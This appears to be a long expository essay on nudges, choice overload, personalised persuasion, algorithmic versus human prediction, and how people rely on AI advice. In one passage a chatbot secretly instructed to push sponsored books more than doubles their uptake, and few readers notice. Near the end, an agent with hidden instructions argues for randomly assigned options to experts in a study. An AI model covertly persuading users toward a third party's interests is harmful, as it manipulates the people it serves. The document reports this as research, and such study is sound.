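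In the model, position is assumed to affect only what people look at. But shoppers who expect the best items to come first may also think better of an item because it is at the top, much as they treat a default as a recommendation. An experiment that randomizes the order measures the two effects together.

Salvi and colleagues used the same logic when they chose at random which eBooks to promote. Books near the top of the search results had an advantage of about 2 percentage points over chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 6.5), so the true effect of position could be zero or several points. Either would be much smaller than the fivefold difference that position made to Claude Sonnet 4's purchases. This may be because regular readers have their own tastes to guide them.

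### The number of options

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment at an upmarket grocery shop. On two Saturdays they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams and gave everyone who approached it a $1 coupon, as Collins recounts in *Not the jam study again*. The large display attracted 60 per cent of passing customers and the small one 40 per cent. But 30 per cent of visitors to the small display bought jam, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. That makes about 12 sales per 100 passing customers with 6 jams and 2 with 24. In *The Paradox of Choice*, Chou calls these purchase rates the canonical evidence for choice overload.

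Later experiments often failed to find the same effect. Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder (2010), in *Can there ever be too many options?*, pooled 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero. Results varied considerably, since more options did harm in some experiments and helped in others, and the researchers could not find any conditions that reliably produced overload. According to Science 2.0's report on their food findings, *Too many choices*, more options tended to help when people already had clear preferences.

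In *Choice overload* (2015), Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that large selections cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, and when people are unsure what they want or want to decide with little effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect of the number of options.

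A calculation shows how a shorter list can help. Suppose a jam's value to a shopper is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and examining each jam costs c points of effort. A shopper who examines n jams and takes the best can expect

100n/(n + 1) − cn.

If c, the number of points subtracted for each jam on the table, is 1, a table of 6 jams is worth 79.7 and a table of 24 is worth 72. If c is 0.1, the larger table is better, at 93.6 compared with 85.1. The way the six jams are chosen also matters. Even when c is 1, an aid that always kept the best of the 24 jams among its six would give the shopper 96 − 6 = 90, compared with 79.7 for a random six.

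A longer list does not harm a shopper who is willing to stop early, since examining nine jams and ignoring the rest gives 81. Long lists do harm when people feel obliged to compare everything, or when they avoid choosing at all because they don't want to compare.

### How strong nudges are overall

Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 measured effects of nudges and reported an average Cohen's d of 0.43, a small to medium effect, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. Such an average can be too high if journals prefer positive results. Suppose a nudge really raises uptake by 2 percentage points, and many small trials each measure this with a standard error of 4 points. A trial will find a statistically significant increase only if its estimate is about 8 points or more. If journals publish only those trials, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true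 effect.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their method averages over several models of selective publication, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. They ran it once on all the results and again on only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
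|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as feedback | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. For nudges as a whole, the full data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, while the most precise results favour some effect by about 3 to 1. For information nudges, the evidence against an average effect is strong, at about 34 to 1. For structural nudges, the evidence is inconclusive, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. Szászi and colleagues also found a corrected average of about zero using a different method, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

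Data Colada criticised averaging such different interventions, because the average effect of a pension default and a calorie label describes neither. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation is important. Their own analysis had found that effects varied within every type of nudge, so some nudges may work well even where the average effect is zero. Defaults are the most likely to do so. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked studies of defaults for publication bias and found signs that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they urged caution because the results vary so much.

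Government trials avoid much of the problem, provided that researchers can see all of them. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained data on every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for public bodies. The data covered 126 trials and 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these trials (from roughly 17.5 to 19 per cent), compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals (from roughly 26 to 35 per cent). Selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference, and differences in the nudges themselves accounted for most of the rest.

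In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) also compared the government results with people's predictions. Most forecasters had expected larger effects, but people who worked on nudges professionally were almost exactly right. An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile when a nudge costs no more than an email, because 14,000 more people take the encouraged action for every million who receive it.

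More recently, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Even a nudge that clearly changes a choice may not achieve its purpose. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, by Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, reports a field trial that made it harder for credit card holders to see the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. After six months, the share of cardholders who paid exactly the minimum was 23 per cent lower, but credit card debt had not significantly fallen. Many cardholders had chosen an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum. Others had not set up an automatic payment at all, and missed payments rose.

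### What software adds

A cafeteria manager can rearrange the food, but every customer sees the same counter. Software can test different versions on different customers, tailor the display to each person, and keep changing it as new data arrive. Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for this combination. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route to a driver, who is free to ignore it. If the driver does, the app works out another route from the car's new position and the current traffic.

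Yeung describes three uses of data about people's behaviour. The software adjusts each person's options in response to what that person does. The company also receives the data and can use them for other purposes. Trends across the whole population lead to further changes in what each person sees. A single change can affect millions of people at once.

Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but bases this on how they work and does not measure their effect. Still, there is good reason to expect tailoring nudges to individuals to help, because a uniform nudge can harm people who differ from the average. *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, published in Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of a nudge towards spending less that also led tightwads to cut spending that was already too low.

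People can respond very differently to a nudge even when tailoring it would gain little. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, show this with a shop that can send either of two messages. Let x be a customer's income on a scale where the average is 5 and almost everyone is between 0 and 10. Suppose customers spend 22 + 0.5x on average after message A and 34 − 1.5x after message B. B works better below an income of 6, and A works better above it. Sending everyone B brings in an average of 26.5 per customer, compared with 26.9 if each customer gets the message that works better for them.

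Now suppose they spend 17 + 0.5x after A and 39 − 1.5x after B. The responses depend on income just as much as before, but A does better than B only at incomes above 11, which practically nobody has, so the shop should send everyone B. Tailoring helps only if different messages work best for different people. It gains little when the same people respond well to every message, or when one message is far better than the rest.

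Shchetkina and Berman then applied five methods of personalisation to two large trials of messages encouraging flu vaccination. The trial with the retailer Walmart tested 22 messages, and the trial with the Penn and Geisinger health systems tested 19. Personalisation improved on the best single message by 4 per cent in the Walmart trial and by 18 per cent in the Penn-Geisinger trial. The difference arose mainly because responses to the same message varied more in the Penn-Geisinger trial, where the researchers also had more relevant information about each patient.

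*Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement* (Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a nudge based on loss aversion, covering nearly 500,000 visits to a German online fashion shop. Some visitors saw a banner urging them to secure a discount, and others saw one urging them not to lose it. The wording made no difference on average. To find out whether it worked on some people, the researchers gave 582 visitors a 15 per cent voucher, which they could keep or gamble for a larger or smaller one. Those who seemed more loss averse responded well to the "don't lose" banner, and the others responded badly.

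Bauer and colleagues then trained software to predict loss aversion from data that any website receives, such as a visitor's browser and device. Showing the "don't lose" banner only to visitors with high predicted loss aversion raised the shop's revenue by 1.6 per cent. A standard method of identifying responsive visitors directly from the trial data, without measuring loss aversion, produced no significant gain. The software-based method works by finding the people most open to this form of pressure, and the study gives no reason to think that visitors benefited from buying more.

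Tailored advice can also do worse than general advice. *When Algorithmic Nudging Backfires* describes a trial in which 4,322 customers received retirement-saving advice based either on a machine-learning model or on what people had invested on average. The model's advice improved outcomes for people with managerial backgrounds but backfired for those with backgrounds in computer science. The researchers estimate that giving the model's advice only to the most receptive customers could raise contributions by up to 34 per cent.

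The people who respond most to reminders are not always those who most need help. Stanford GSB reports that in a trial with more than 53,000 college students, reminders to apply for financial aid worked best on students who were already somewhat inclined to apply and had little effect on those who were unlikely to. A system that sent reminders where they had the largest effect would therefore miss the students who were unlikely to apply.

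Language models make it easy to write a different message for each person. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such messages for five weeks with 233 students in Beijing. All the students received weekly reports on their electricity and hot water use. One group's reports also contained suggestions that a language model had written from the student's profile, recent use and earlier messages. Compared with students who received a plain text report, this group used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room each day, and its rate of saving was 18 points better. The effect on hot water was smaller and uncertain. The other groups received no suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether personalizing the advice made a difference.

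A conversational assistant also chooses the words that describe each option, and these can affect choices much more than the order does. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than twice as many readers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them as when it only listed sponsored books first. Results did not differ significantly among the five language models tested. Only 22 per cent of readers who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though most of those who did could say which books it had favoured. Chatbot users rated the experience more highly than people who used the search engine, but were no more confident that their book suited them.

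### Asking people to choose

A company can avoid setting a default by requiring people to choose, which is called active choosing. Its defenders argue that people know more about their own lives than outsiders do, and that officials who set defaults make mistakes. Companies may also set defaults that serve their own interests. Some defenders add that people are entitled to decide for themselves even when they will decide badly. The organ donation experiment illustrates the practical case for active choosing, since asking people to choose gave a very different result from a default against donating.

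People's choices also provide information that software would otherwise have to guess. *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2025) reports a trial of payments for exercise among 6,800 adults in urban India with diabetes or high blood pressure. Letting people choose their own incentive from a carefully designed menu increased the programme's effect on exercise by 80 per cent compared with offering everyone the same scheme, at no extra cost. It worked about as well as assigning incentives using extensive personal data. The trial tested payments, not nudges, but the result suggests that letting people choose can sometimes replace profiling them.

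In *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein objects that some people would prefer not to choose, so making them choose for their own good is itself paternalistic. They may be busy, lack expertise, find the subject painful, or not want to be responsible for a bad outcome. His examples of required choosing range from fines for not voting, as in Australia, to computers that people cannot use until they have picked their privacy settings.

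People can be wrong about when to delegate. They may not know that a default is bad for them, or may avoid an hour's reading now and end up much worse off later. Sunstein accepts this in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, but notes that opponents of paternalism usually respond to such mistakes by offering better information, not by taking the choice away. Because people tend to be overconfident, their decisions to delegate may even be unusually likely to be right. Sunstein allows that forcing a choice can be justified where it won't lead to more or worse errors and people need to learn or develop their own preferences.

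Sunstein's preferred compromise, "simplified active choosing", asks people whether they want to choose for themselves or accept a default. A social network could ask new users this before showing them a page of privacy settings. But some people would rather not answer even that question, and Sunstein concedes that they might prefer a plain default.

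## Statistical prediction compared with human intuition

How much people gain or lose by letting software make a decision depends on how well they would have decided themselves. Psychologists have long compared people's predictions with those of statistical formulas by using the same cases for both and checking which predictions were closer to what happened. In these comparisons, people make their predictions without seeing the formula's. The next section covers people who work with an AI's advice.

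### From Meehl to Grove

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 comparisons between statistical formulas and human judgment. Most of the people making the predictions were clinical psychologists, who predicted outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) reports that Meehl also had to defend making the comparison at all, against critics who thought the two methods were not really rivals.

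The formulas did not need careful tuning. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 of their graduate students. The formulas used three facts from each student's application: an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Dawes measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and ratings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

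The admissions committee's assessments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although Dawes could make this comparison for only 23 students. Regression, a method that finds the weights that best fit one set of cases, scored 0.38 when Dawes tested it on other students. A formula with no fitted weights did better still, at 0.48:

score = z₁ + z₂ + z₃

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the student is above or below average on one of the three facts.

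These correlations are all low. The committee explains about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, regression 14 per cent and equal weights 23 per cent (the squares of the correlations). A dean dismissed the formula's advantage, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming, without reason, that somebody could predict the rest.

Dawes and Corrigan compared several kinds of formula on five tasks. One kind, a model of the judge, used regression to imitate a person's past answers and then replaced that person. Another gave each fact a random weight and fixed only its direction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table shows average correlations with the correct answers.

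| Task | People | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
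| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Models trained only on human judges' answers predicted outcomes more accurately than the judges did. The only plausible explanation Kahneman and Klein see is that people are inconsistent and often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice. The model applies a person's usual approach every time. But formulas with random weights did about as well as these models, so the particular weights the judges gave each factor contributed little to the models' accuracy.

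The weights in a formula matter less than one might expect because different weights often lead to similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated and vary by the same amount, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction matter far more, and Dawes thinks experts are good at this. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

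Dawes looked for outstanding experts and found few, although defenders of intuition often suggested that the researchers had picked poor ones. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, the average officer classified 74 per cent correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine officers did better.

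Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the two did equally well in 65. Formulas therefore did at least as well as people in 94 per cent of the studies. Where the two perform equally well, the formula can still be preferable if it is quicker and cheaper. However, this count leaves out the consequences of different errors. A doctor who raises more false alarms than a formula but misses fewer cancers may be the better choice, even if the doctor is less accurate overall.

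### Bias and noise

Some arithmetic shows why consistency is worth so much. Bias is a forecaster's average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Leaving aside what no one can predict,

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a nurse estimates how many days patients will stay in hospital, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 days too high or 4 days too low. The nurse's bias is 2 days and the noise is 6 days, so the mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A formula whose estimates are always 4 days too high has a bias of 4 days and no noise, so its mean squared error is 16. The formula has the lower error despite having twice the bias, because the nurse's estimates are as far out as the formula's half the time and twice as far out the rest of the time.

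Events that nobody can foresee, such as a sudden complication, add the same amount to both scores. If they add 100, the scores become 140 and 116. The formula now looks only slightly better, although it has removed 60 per cent of the avoidable error. This is one reason a useful formula can have an unimpressive correlation.

People can also reduce noise without a formula by averaging their estimates. If n nurses like the one in the example make independent errors, the mean squared error of their average is 4 + 36/n. With three nurses this is 16, the same as the formula's, and with four it falls to 13. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the nurses share, but if the hospital notices that estimates from the nurses or the formula are consistently too high, it can subtract the average excess.

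A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same case, but a language model may not. Its answers can also depend on details that should be irrelevant, such as a product's position on the page. When these details vary by chance, they add noise, just as a person's mood does. If a hundred doctors all follow the same model, they will all repeat its bias, whereas their own differing biases would partly cancel out.

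### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein studied how experts such as firefighters succeed. They expected to disagree when they began writing together, but found they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert needs long practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn them. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which an experienced person notices a familiar pattern and remembers what it means, much as anyone can hear that a friend on the phone is tired.

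Fire commanders usually think of one plausible plan instead of comparing options. They imagine carrying it out and change it only if they foresee a problem. This works because burning buildings give warning signs and commanders have seen many fires. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular cases uncovered their cues. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, and some had not appeared in the medical literature, so a formula built from the published signs would have missed them.

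Picking stocks fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting fails it too. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. By contrast, the people who estimated the values of ellipses in Dawes's table had a fixed rule to discover and learned the right answer after every attempt. Their correlation of 0.84 was more than twice what people achieved on any other task.

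Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which made his hunches look correct.

Confidence does not reliably show whether these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Skill at one task also may not extend to another. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much less so at spotting fraud.

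Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations. The first is when cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect them and apply them consistently. The second is when an environment is almost perfectly predictable, where people know what to do but occasionally stop paying attention. This is why software can run an airport's trains better than a driver.

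### Simple rules, scarce data and changing conditions

A formula that learns its weights from a small sample can also be noisy, because a different sample would have produced different weights. Equal weights don't change from sample to sample, which reduces noise, but they are probably somewhat wrong, which adds bias. According to Dawes, regression tends to predict new cases less well than equal weights do until the sample has about 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula.

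Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out in *Homo Heuristicus* that the early comparisons were slightly unfair, since researchers tested regression on new cases but did not do the same for equal weights. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this with 20 data sets. In each, the task was to say which of two things scored higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the original data better than equal weights did, but it predicted new data less accurately on average.

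An even simpler rule, "take-the-best", beat both. It considers one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first clue that tells the two options apart. When guessing which of two cities is larger, for example, a clue might be whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city does, the rule picks that city and stops. Otherwise, it moves on to the next clue. The rule needed 2.4 clues on average, while the other methods used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton had expected it to lose a little accuracy, and experienced decision theorists guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

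This evidence favours simple rules over complicated ones, but it does not show that hunches are better than rules. The tests applied the simple rules with complete consistency, so the results support intuition only to the extent that people reason by such rules and apply them consistently.

Simple rules can also work better when the world changes. Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate the share of doctor visits related to flu. Google's engineers examined 50 million search terms and built an algorithm with 45 variables. As Gigerenzer (2023) recounts in *Psychological AI*, the algorithm had learned that flu peaks in winter, so it underestimated the swine flu outbreak that began in spring 2009. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

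Gigerenzer and colleagues compared the predictions of Google Flu Trends with a rule anyone could apply, which was to assume that this week's figure will equal the latest one available. Between 2007 and 2015 the rule was wrong by 9 per cent on average, and Google Flu Trends by 20 per cent.

Gigerenzer concludes that complex algorithms generally work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, like chess. Flu fits this description only roughly. In a separate comparison, more complex models were no more accurate than the simple rule one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network was the most accurate at three or four weeks. Last week's figure is a good predictor of this week's but a poor predictor of next month's, so a model that can anticipate a change is more useful for longer forecasts.

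### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Bail judges decide whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends heavily on what the defendant would do if released. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, which gives software a lot of data to learn from. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict crime by released defendants and simulated what would happen if its predictions determined who was jailed. In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

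Court records show what defendants did after a hearing only if a judge released them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one arrives in court with an employer who promises to supervise him and the other threatens a witness in the corridor. The judge releases only the first, who commits no crime. An algorithm that uses only the records will predict that people like the second are safe to release, and because he was not released, there is no outcome to check that prediction against.

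Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 commit crimes, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 do. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 80 and jails the ten it ranks as riskiest. If six of those ten had committed crimes when released, 70 people remain free, of whom 10 commit crimes. That is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number jailed, and the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

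The same method cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. Estimating that requires further assumptions about how much information the judges had that is missing from the records. All these figures also assume that the algorithm's choices take effect, but judges can overrule a risk score, as the courtroom trials discussed later show.

Judges also never find out what the people they jailed would have done if released, so they can't learn when they were too harsh. This makes bail a poor environment for developing the reliable intuition that Kahneman and Klein describe.

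The problem arises wherever researchers test software on data from the human decisions it might replace. If doctors order biopsies only for patients who worry them, nobody knows how many of the others had cancer. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for estimating from such data how well a system would do. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed these methods and tried them out on a criminal justice case.

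### When people have other aims

Comparing human and statistical predictions assumes that the person and the software have the same goal. Suppose a judge weighs the expected harm of releasing a defendant against the harm of jailing him, and rates the harm of a crime at 100. One defendant has a 30 per cent chance of committing a crime and is the only carer for two children, so she rates the harm of jailing him at 40. Another has a 20 per cent chance and no dependants, so she rates the harm of jailing him at 10. She releases the first, because the expected harm of releasing him is 30, which is less than 40, and jails the second, because 20 is more than 10. An algorithm that only predicted crime would rank the first defendant as the greater risk, so her decisions would look like mistakes when compared with its ranking.

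Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and checked some of the other things judges might care about. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could do this while also reducing racial disparities. These results make it harder to argue that judges were giving up accuracy to be fair or to prevent the worst crimes. The checks did not cover every legitimate aim, such as keeping a family together.

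One could defend any decision by imagining an aim that would justify it, so researchers look for patterns that are hard to explain except as errors. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of bail judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the other judges predict well.

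Policymakers can sometimes separate their aims from the predictions. Dawes describes a dispute in 1974 over which bullets the Denver police should use. The police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and called in ballistics experts to support their case. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers only what mattered to them, which was stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. They asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on these points.

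The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet was more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the one the police were using, and the Denver city council adopted it. If the most effective bullet had also been the most harmful, better ratings would not have settled the dispute, and someone would have had to decide how much extra injury was acceptable.

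## How people accept or reject AI advice

When a person uses a decision aid, the outcome depends on which advice they follow. Reliance is the extent to which a person follows the aid's advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

### When advice makes people more accurate

Suppose a person answers 70 per cent of questions correctly alone, an AI answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Let r be the share of right advice that the person adopts, and o the share of wrong advice. Whenever they reject the advice, they give their own answer. Their accuracy is then

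0.8[r + (1 − r)0.7] + 0.2(1 − o)0.7,

which simplifies to 0.70 + 0.24r − 0.14o.

Here 0.24 is the share of questions that the AI gets right and the person would get wrong (0.8 × 0.3), and 0.14 is the share that the AI gets wrong and the person would get right (0.2 × 0.7). On the remaining questions both are right or both are wrong, so following the advice makes no difference.

| Right advice adopted (r) | Wrong advice adopted (o) | Accuracy |
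|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 84.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 94% |

A person who adopts right and wrong advice equally often can't beat the AI, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and can match it only by following all its advice. A person and an AI can therefore do better together than either would alone, which is called complementarity, only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who adopts 90 per cent of the right advice needs to reject only a little over 17 per cent of the wrong advice to beat the AI. Someone who adopts only 60 per cent of the right advice has to reject about 69 per cent of the wrong advice, because they lose so much accuracy by ignoring an adviser that is usually right.

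The person must also be able to answer some questions that the AI gets wrong. Otherwise, rejecting wrong advice wouldn't help them, and they could score at most 80 per cent.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. The table gives the averages as Hedges' g, which uses the same scale as Cohen's d.

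| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

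People working with an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result for creating content might be due to chance, but it was significantly higher than the result for choosing between options.

The combination of person and AI did best where people were better than the AI, which the formula alone would not predict. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent, adopting 90 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice would raise the person's accuracy only to 80.6 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

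One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they would have got the same score by following 78 per cent of the advice without telling good from bad. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. On the same assumption, people must have rejected more than three-quarters of the wrong advice on pictures they would have classified correctly alone.

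Even skilled people can make worse judgments when they use AI advice. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, when AI systems were weaker than today's. Since AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more combinations of people and AI probably do worse than the AI alone. The results also varied widely, and the researchers could explain only some of the variation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but it is based on four results and could easily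 be due to chance.

An employer may have to keep a person in charge for legal or safety reasons. The right comparison is then between that person's work with and without the AI, rather than between their joint work and that of whichever does better alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own software for sorting emails that employees had flagged as suspicious. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate.

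Participants in most of the experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

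The average result against the better partner was slightly positive when people received feedback (g = 0.12) and negative when they did not (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also found in three studies with data on individual answers that people learned to side with a better AI over time, provided they had useful signals to learn from.

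### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists often measure reliance on numerical advice by how far people move towards it. If someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an estimate of 160 and settles on 120, they have moved a third of the way. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) states that people typically move about that far towards another person's advice, although averaging the two estimates would be more accurate.

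People may treat advice from a machine differently from advice from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. One difference is that these participants had not first seen the algorithm make mistakes.

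Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. These people also made more accurate forecasts, because small changes to a good forecast do less harm than discarding it.

Greater willingness to use an algorithm raises both r and o. In the earlier example, raising both from 60 to 90 per cent increases accuracy from 76 to 79 per cent. The same change would reduce a person's accuracy if the AI were less accurate than the person.

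### Experts working with an agent that takes sides

Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work, an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, with a randomised trial of 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of things like policies and treatments.

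The participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their job was to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then to recommend expanding the programme or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
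| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the instructions, and none guessed.

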